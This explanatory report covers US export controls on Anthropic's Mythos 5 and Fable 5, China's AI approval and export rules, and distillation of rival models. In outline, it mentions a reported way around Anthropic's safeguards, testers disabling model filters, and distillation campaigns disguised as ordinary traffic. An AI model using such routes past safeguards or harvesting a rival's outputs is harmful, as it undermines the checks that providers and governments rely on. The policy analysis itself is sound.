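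Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls still applied to everyone else and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards, because Mythos 5 had few users and the government knew who they were.

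On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Lutnick credited a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

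Anthropic made three commitments that Lutnick listed in the June 30 letter. It would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on procedures for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Its own announcement went further:

- Government testers would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
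- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards.
- It would supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers considered the old safeguards strong, even though their weakness had prompted the order. In that case, the early access and the reporting may have mattered more to the settlement than the repair did.

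Under the settlement, Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### What an is-informed letter does

Export rules usually work through public lists. BIS describes a category of goods, software or technology, and exporters can look up whether their product needs a license. Lutnick used a faster tool, the "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule.

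BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its two most powerful AI chips to China, and six weeks later BIS published rules for the whole industry. The Anthropic letter differed mainly in covering every foreigner instead of a few suspicious customers.

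Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first is a section of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second authority before.

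Neither authority fits the order well. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick's order also shut out customers in Britain and Japan. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for the concern, but finds no precedent for extending it to every foreign person. Commerce could have answered that Chinese users already reach American models through proxies in other countries, so a control limited to China would miss them. That would explain why the order applied worldwide, but not why it had to cover foreigners working in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in California.

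In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The order therefore skipped the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary export license application would face.

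### Whether access is an export

To require a license when a foreign user sends a question to a hosted model and receives an answer, Commerce has to show that something has been exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might try to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. So a control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

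A model's individual answers might also qualify as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and working attack code could meet that definition. Just Security has argued that frontier models can probably generate technical information that existing export rules already restrict. However, those rules are designed for a known sender passing fixed information to a known recipient, while a model continually writes new answers for strangers. Lutnick's letter doesn't rely on this theory. It names the two models and doesn't mention particular answers.

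The government's case is weakest for access to the running model. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. They cover only a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, not just make access to it possible. A Fable user sees neither the model's weights nor its design, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chat as a release.

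Commerce's best reply would be that access does reveal something of the technology if a Chinese laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a controlled release.

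Members of Congress seem to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and it might not settle the matter even if it became law. Its most obvious use is for chips in foreign data centers, which are already controlled items. To regulate remote access to a model, Commerce would still have to establish that the model is a controlled item.

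Anthropic might also have relied on an exception in the export regulations for most published software and technology. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defense because Fable was so widely available. The argument seems weaker for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, since Anthropic's customers could use Fable but could not copy or share it.

No court has decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*; Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded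 its powers and that Fable's output counts as informational material, which the emergency-powers law protects.

Legion dropped the suit in July after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Another short shutdown could end the same way, with the government lifting its order before a judge can rule on it. Commerce can therefore threaten another shutdown without having shown that it has the power to order one.

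### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a more orderly approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control on closed-model weights with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Training computation is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it in advance and know whether the rule applies.

The rule governed copies of a model's weights. An American company that wanted to place a covered model on servers abroad might need a license, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. A customer in Brazil who only wanted to ask the model questions did not need one. The rule excluded all open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

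Commerce announced the rescission of the rule in May 2025 but left the classification for model weights in the regulations until November 2026. These facts largely reconcile three differing accounts of what happened to the rule. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025, and Mayer Brown describes only a policy of not enforcing it.

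The administration had said that the Diffusion Rule would stifle American innovation, but the letter it sent to Anthropic a year later was much harsher. The rule would not have affected Fable's foreign customers. Anthropic also had only an evening to respond to the letter, whereas the rule set a numerical threshold that companies could plan around.

With the classification gone, Commerce would need a new letter or a new rule to control weights. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course, in which BIS would put models with specified technical characteristics in its temporary category for items not yet on the regular list. All developers would then know which capabilities worry the government, and BIS could still act faster than with a normal rule.

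### Open weights before and after publication

Many of the models that worry American officials are open. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints.

Timing matters legally as well as practically. Before publication, the weights are private technology and the exception for published material does not apply, so BIS could in principle send an American developer a letter forbidding it to post them. After publication, the exception probably puts them outside the regulations.

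A ban on posting weights would probably be challenged in court, because the government would be blocking publication in advance. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules on encryption software, and federal judges held that source code is protected speech. The government loosened those rules before the Supreme Court could consider the question. Model weights are less readable than source code, so a court could treat them differently.

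Once a model is public, the government can only control what people need to use it. BIS can restrict the chips and rented computing that large models require. It can also require a license before an American engineer gives private technical help to a foreign user. These measures make a large model harder to run at scale or improve. They do little to stop someone from running a small model, or a hacker from renting a server for a weekend.

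The Diffusion Rule reflected these limits by exempting published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the exemption for putting most open-source development beyond the reach of the controls. An earlier essay in Just Security, by contrast, argues that controls would make developers of open models check who their users are, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful. It recommends judging each model separately.

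A third essay, also in Just Security, predicts that limits on American open models would push other countries toward Chinese ones. The prediction is plausible but untested, because the United States has never imposed such limits. If BIS had blocked the release of Amazon's Ergo, a foreign developer could have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Controlling models before publication would deny a rival something important only if an American company planned to publish a model with a dangerous skill that no downloadable model already had.

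### Weighing the benefits and the damage

The main attraction of licensing access is speed. Two of the most capable models in the world went offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. A new law would have taken at least months, and a published rule weeks. A government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

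Licensing also controls access to the most capable American models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A license requirement can keep such a model from a foreign intelligence service while still letting a trusted hospital or power company use it, as the June 26 exemption showed.

Kessler told Congress about another benefit. The June 2026 executive order on AI only invites companies to show the government their models before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". That knowledge may well produce cooperation, but it also makes the voluntary system partly compulsory, under a power that no court has confirmed.

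The June order may have denied adversaries very little. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have produced the same results with Kimi K2.7. The order is easier to defend as a precaution against a worse weakness that someone might have found next. Anthropic said nobody had found a way to unlock Fable's dangerous abilities broadly, but it expected that someone eventually would. But by that reasoning, the government would have to keep every frontier model off the market.

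The order also affected allies and Americans far more than people in China, whom Anthropic already refused to serve. Chinese users who got in through proxies lost access, but only because everyone did. A license that applied only to foreigners would require every user to prove their nationality, and the people most determined to get in could borrow or buy an American identity.

Critics describe two larger risks: customers may move to Chinese models, and foreign governments may decide they cannot depend on American ones. The evidence for the first is weak. An essay in Lawfare argues that withholding American models doesn't keep the United States ahead, citing developments around the time of the shutdown, such as Z.AI's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order. But a company can't develop a frontier model in a day, so Z.AI must have been working on that release long before Lutnick wrote to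 Anthropic.

Showing that customers left would require comparing what foreign companies bought before and after June 12. The comparison would be hard to interpret because the cheaper Kimi K3 arrived in July, so a company that switched that summer might have been worried about Washington or might just have wanted to save money. Legion sued to get Fable back, which suggests that at least one customer did not consider the alternatives good enough.

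The evidence that foreign governments are worried is stronger. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies and left them uncertain about future access, though it didn't name the governments or measure the damage. Still, allied security teams lost a service they were using, and Lutnick kept the right to cut it off again. Worry about losing access could lead a country to adopt Chinese models, but also to build its own or keep contracts with several suppliers. Lawyers at Spencer Fane now advise companies to consider requiring their AI vendors to have a substitute ready.

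Anthropic's feud with the administration made the problem worse. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests a wider concern about new models. But a foreign customer has to consider that a supplier could lose its license over a political quarrel.

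Published criteria would reduce that uncertainty with little harm to security. Tech Policy Press notes that the government has no public standard linking CAISI's findings to particular restrictions. Anthropic has proposed part of one, a score for how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. The score depends on how much the weakness adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find and use it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June weakness would have scored low on the first two measures. Commerce could still have acted despite a low score, but it would have had to explain why.

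## China's controls on foreign models and on its own

Since 2023, the Chinese government has decided by law which AI services the public in China may use, and no American model has passed its rules. In October 2026 it began requiring companies to register many transfers of advanced AI technology abroad, and it published a draft list of technologies whose export it would license or forbid. Most of the export rules are still in draft, and the draft is milder than what officials discussed with companies that summer.

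### How a model gets permission to serve the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies wrote the main entry rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A bank or university laboratory that uses a model only internally doesn't need approval.

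A developer applies through the provincial branch of the CAC. It files a description of the model and its training data, and a safety assessment. It also submits its user agreement, its instructions to data labelers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves, then send the case to Beijing for a decision.

A 2024 technical standard, since made a national standard, sets out the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The list of risks begins with threats to state power and national unity and also includes discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

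The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions are about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review, and lawyers generally tell clients to expect several months. Chinese developers regularly pass it, and by the spring of 2025 the CAC had approved more than 300 services. An app built on an approved model needs only a shorter local registration, but the standard doesn't let a public service use another company's model unless that model has been through the review. A Chinese startup therefore can't offer the public an app built on an American model.

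These tests reveal little about whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt the review to cover such dangers. Under some proposals, each country would accept the other's test results.

### Why no American model has approval

The leading American developers don't want to serve China. OpenAI cut off Chinese developers' access to its models in July 2024. Anthropic blocks users and companies in China and other countries it considers adversarial, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Since September 2025 it has also refused majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A developer that applied to serve China would have to train its model to respect Chinese political limits and give the government a list of the words it blocks, which members of Congress would be unlikely to forgive.

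Beijing might not approve an American model even if its developer applied. In November 2024 a Chinese official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a long and difficult process unless they worked with local partners. Apple, which already follows Chinese content rules to sell phones in China, uses OpenAI's models for its AI features in the United States but chose Alibaba's for China. Nobody can tell how the CAC would treat an application from one of the main American labs until one applies.

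Chinese authorities long tolerated engineers who used American models through proxies, perhaps because this gave Chinese companies good tools while the public stayed on approved services.

That tolerance weakened in July 2026. On July 8 the National Vulnerability Database, a platform under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It said the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic's servers without their consent. Alibaba had already told employees they could not use Claude Code from July 10, according to people familiar with the matter cited by CBS News.

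Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it hid code in Claude Code to track users' locations and catch people who were distilling its models, Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. Anthropic responded to the Chinese warning by saying that users in China were never supposed to have the program. That doesn't answer the complaint about consent, since a user anywhere might object to hidden tracking. However, the two sides broadly agree about what the code did.

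The database's warning covered only versions released between April and late June, and it told users to uninstall them or upgrade to a newer version without the tracking code. Some accounts suggest a broader warning, including MacCarthy's, which describes an instruction to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models. A government determined to keep Chinese programmers off Claude would probably not have recommended the upgrade. MacCarthy nevertheless expects a more serious crackdown on American models.

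### What officials and scholars proposed in July

In the same week, Reuters reported that MOFCOM was considering limits on foreign access to China's own best models. The ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI over the previous month. They discussed both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones, according to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Two related ideas were to treat the leak or theft of private AI technology as a national security crime and to limit who could invest in Chinese AI companies. Reuters' sources said that officials had decided nothing and that any limits might apply only to future models.

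Reuters couldn't learn how the ministry's limits would work. A panel of Chinese legal scholars had suggested that developers make a simple filing for basic tools, undergo a security review for stronger ones, and keep the most sensitive models inside China. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favors tighter chip controls, attributes a similar scheme to the ministry. TNW's version seems more reliable because it separates the scholars' idea from what Reuters learned about the meetings.

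Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that officials were considering a more specific plan, which would stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced Chinese models but still let them use the models online. Officials also asked companies about limits on sending training data abroad and about barring foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and drive away foreign customers, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

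The plan to block downloads was in tension with China's public position. That same month, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling on countries to encourage open source and sharing.

### The October draft

On October 16, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. To export a restricted technology, a company must get preliminary approval before negotiating seriously with a foreign buyer, and then a license once it has a contract.

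The catalogue dates from 2001, and the government has used it in a dispute over AI before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added technology for personalized recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Chinese permission to sell the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. The government can also change the catalogue quickly. A revision in July 2025 took effect the day it was published, according to the commerce ministry's notice (2025).

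The new draft covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, 23 of which concern AI. The prohibited AI technologies include tools that use AI to generate and vary malicious code, the core technologies of models trained on the data that China considers most sensitive, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed for defense or critical infrastructure.

The restricted list includes models with at least 2 trillion parameters and models with certain world-leading abilities, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit.

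But the ministry exempted most of the ways foreigners get Chinese models. Its spokesperson said that the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China (the full question-and-answer statement is in Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue*, 2026). Using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as an export, but installing a copy on a customer's servers abroad would. Models already published as open source would be exempt, and future open-source releases would get automatic licenses.

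Automatic licensing reverses the plan that the Financial Times described in July. Lobbying may have contributed to this change. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations said that the draft changed over several months and that officials adopted many of the companies' suggestions. They spoke to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, whose article appears in Wallstreetcn's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*. The account has an interest in presenting the process as consultative, but the Financial Times' report of industry warnings supports this part of the story.

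One part of the policy, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any technology on the draft list. Under the ministries' Announcement No. 48 (2026), the requirement covers sales of the technology, licenses for use abroad and takeovers by foreign owners, including deals already under way. The company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list and, if so, report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

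By October 22, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed open releases and licenses for overseas use, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, although some readers took the news as permission to operate abroad. The two cases show that the new procedure can be quick.

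| Measure | Who put it forward | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the most sensitive models inside China | Legal scholars | Academic proposal |
| Stopping foreigners from downloading the best models' weights | Officials, in talks reported in July | The October draft gives open releases automatic licenses instead |
| Treating leaks and theft of AI as national security crimes | Discussed in July, according to Reuters | No announced decision |
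| Licenses and bans for 23 AI technologies | MOFCOM and the science ministry | Draft; public comments closed on November 15 |
| Registration before export | MOFCOM and the science ministry | In force since October 16 |

### Comparing the Chinese and American designs

Suppose Moonshot finishes a model with 3 trillion parameters, an American developer finishes one of similar ability, and both want to sell to a hospital company in Brazil. The Chinese draft and current American rules would treat them differently.

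| How the hospitals get the model | Moonshot, under the draft | The American developer |
|---|---|---|
| They use it over the internet | No license | No license, unless BIS sends a letter like the one it sent Anthropic |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud in Brazil | License, which can be automatic | No standing rule on weights since November 2026 |
| They install a private copy on their own servers | Ordinary license | No standing rule on weights since November 2026 |
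| They download weights that the developer has just published | Automatic license for the developer | No license, though BIS could try to forbid publication beforehand |

The two governments differ most over hosted access. Commerce's June order targeted what foreigners might do with hosted models. The Chinese draft does not regulate hosted access to restricted models and focuses instead on who acquires the technology.

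The draft is therefore better at keeping Chinese technology under Chinese control than at preventing misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), MOFCOM said the controls were partly meant to stop systems that can autonomously write malicious software from threatening critical infrastructure. But a foreign hacker could use a restricted model through its website. The developer might notice and close the account, but the export rules would not require it to.

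The draft is much better suited to another of Beijing's worries, which is that Chinese AI companies will move abroad or sell themselves to foreigners. As of July, the authorities were investigating Manus, a Chinese startup connected to the American company Meta, for possible export violations in its efforts to leave the country, according to FDD. A company that publishes its weights gets an automatic license, but one that comes under foreign ownership must register the change now and might later need a license for the technology it takes with it.

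Yuyuan Tantian lists three of the draft's tests: more than 10^26 computational operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability ranked in the world's top ten. The US Diffusion Rule also used the first threshold. The ranking is harder to plan around than the other two because it depends on which models competitors have released and on who does the ranking. But it could catch an efficient model that falls below the size limit, as Z.AI's GLM-5.4 does.

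Chinese companies also got more warning than Anthropic did. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, consulted the leading companies, and then gave the public a month to comment. But an American customer challenged the June order in court, and a Chinese company would be much less likely to sue MOFCOM.

Yuyuan Tantian also argues that the United States sorts countries into friends and rivals, while China applies objective technical standards to everyone. The Diffusion Rule did favor close allies. But the Chinese draft distinguishes between countries too, because MOFCOM promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua, report both this promise and the ministry's assurance that the revision targets no country.

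### The argument in China over open release

By releasing their models openly, Chinese developers have gained customers who might never have trusted a service hosted in China. Foreign engineers adapt the models and share improvements that the original developers can use. Foreign cloud companies supply computing power that the developers lack. A country whose hospitals and ministries depend on Chinese models also has a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

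The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that everyone gets the same model, including American labs and foreign intelligence services. This mattered less when Chinese models were well behind. Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing because it showed how much a frontier model could help with cyberattacks. State-aligned Chinese cybersecurity firms called on domestic labs to build something comparable, and Z.AI has since deployed products with similar abilities, according to FDD. If a lab publishes the weights of such a model, attackers can use it against Chinese networks too.

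Yuyuan Tantian answers that openness makes AI safer. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so universities and smaller governments can look for dangers if they have the weights. The account uses this to attack what it calls an American assumption that AI is safe only in the hands of a few. It's a good argument for letting outsiders test models, though a weaker one for publishing a dangerous model, because testers who find a serious problem after publication can warn people but can't recall the copies.

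Other Chinese commentators treat the controls as normal for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, say that companies will still be able to export restricted technology if they follow the rules. The companies' own views are harder to find, because their warnings in July reached the public through anonymous sources and the favorable comments in October came mostly through state media. The Dacheng lawyers said that companies now want clearer instructions.

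MOFCOM's spokesperson named AI-driven generation of malicious code as a prohibited technology and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as a restricted one. The spokesperson did not explain whether a strong general-purpose model, which can do both, belongs on either list. This already matters for Z.AI because of its newest open-weight model's hacking ability. Z.AI can publish a successor under an automatic license if officials class it as a restricted model, but may not be able to export it at all if they decide that it contains the prohibited technology.

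## Limits on training with a rival's outputs

Distillation lets a company gain some of a rival model's abilities by training on that model's answers, without obtaining its weights. Both countries' export rules mostly don't cover it, because only the text of ordinary answers crosses the border. So far, American AI companies have done more than either government to limit it.

### How distillation works

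A developer sends a large set of questions or tasks to a stronger model, the "teacher", and records its answers, its code, or the steps it took to complete a task. The developer discards the bad results and trains a weaker model, the "student", on the rest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the tokens the teacher produced become more probable. After thousands of examples, the student tends to handle similar problems the way the teacher did.

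Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

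A rival's model can also be used to grade answers. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against set criteria. A developer can use such scores in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

How much a student model gains depends on which outputs its developer can collect. In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the complete written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent, according to Xu's *Anthropic Reports Progress Against Distillation* (2026). Xu gives no score for the student before training, so the total gain is unknown, but the result suggests that hiding the full reasoning removes only part of the benefit of copying.

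A developer that owns both models can get better results than one that has only the larger model's answers. Alibaba reported that a small Qwen3 model scored 55.0 percent on a mathematics competition after training on a larger model's saved answers, and 74.4 percent after further training that used the larger model's probabilities to correct the small model's own attempts token by token. A customer of a rival's hosted service normally can't see those probabilities.

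In distillation, the student model learns only from the teacher's answers to questions the developer thought to ask, and doesn't receive the teacher's weights or design. Blocked answers leave further gaps. When British and American government testers measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as one possible explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little about them. The testers had switched the American models' filters off. Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on hacking. Filters don't block everything, since Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Z.AI distilled hacking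 skills from leading American models.

The student doesn't inherit the teacher's filters either, because these are separate programs that run on the provider's computers. Anthropic considers this the main danger of distillation. K3 helped the testers write attack code without refusing. But a developer can add safeguards to any model, distilled or not, so their absence from K3 was Moonshot's choice.

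Providers struggle to recognize distillation because each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any bank might send. The prompt becomes suspicious only when thousands of variations arrive from accounts that seem to act together. High volume alone is weak evidence of distillation. In the largest campaign that Anthropic has described, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about 850 a day per account, far too many for a person to type but normal for a company with automated customer service.

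### What the companies and agencies have counted

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (about 150,000). By September the company had named seven labs. It tied 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

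Anthropic linked accounts to labs through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's logs. The most persuasive evidence comes from the MiniMax campaign. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching the campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch that fast, but the requests also concentrated on the few skills that MiniMax's next model would need.

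Even an accurate count of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect, because a lab may throw away most of what it collects, and the Shanghai researchers needed only 5,000 answers.

The American government made its own accusation on September 8, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

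Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected outputs between late 2024 and mid-2025 and used them to train R1 and V3. Yet their list of teacher models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than six months after R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the end date is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so using it is hardly evidence of theft.

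The claim about the "core" is also hard to reconcile with the advisory's totals. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and billions of tokens are a small fraction of that. A model learns far more from a token of expert reasoning than from a token of random web text, so distillation could still matter a great deal, but the totals don't show that it does.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. Wallstreetcn's *White House Official Accuses Kimi of Copying Anthropic, Kimi Employee Hits Back* reports that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation because Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, which he said would have left 15 days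 to train a frontier model.

Xia left out Fable's first few days on the market, before the June export order. K3 came out 37 days after Fable, but the public could use Fable on fewer than 20 of those days.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from the timing that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher," in a comment quoted by Just Security. His argument is convincing for most of K3's training, because a model of that size first learns from trillions of tokens of text over weeks or months, and Moonshot must have been well into that work before June 9. The argument is weaker for the final stage, when developers refine a nearly finished model on a much smaller set of examples, because Moonshot could have collected some answers from Fable in time. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers also pointed to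 the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

The three agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case had involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, so someone did collect answers from that generation of models.

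The older allegation against Moonshot is more plausible. Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February, early enough to influence K3 throughout its training. Officials instead emphasized the Fable allegation, which was more newsworthy but weaker. To settle the matter, an investigator would need both Anthropic's logs, to check what Moonshot asked, and Moonshot's training data, to check whether it used the answers.

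### Remedies and the proof they require

| Remedy | What someone has to show | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | That a customer broke its agreement by training a competing model | Customers who signed, especially honest ones |
| Technical defenses | Nothing in court; the provider acts on suspicion | All users of the service, including those it wrongly flags |
| Trade Commission order | An unfair act such as trade-secret theft, an imported article and harm to an American industry | Importers and sellers of the product |
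| Entity List | Officials' reasonable belief that a lab threatens American interests | American suppliers of the lab |
| A new law | Whatever Congress decides | Depends on the definition |

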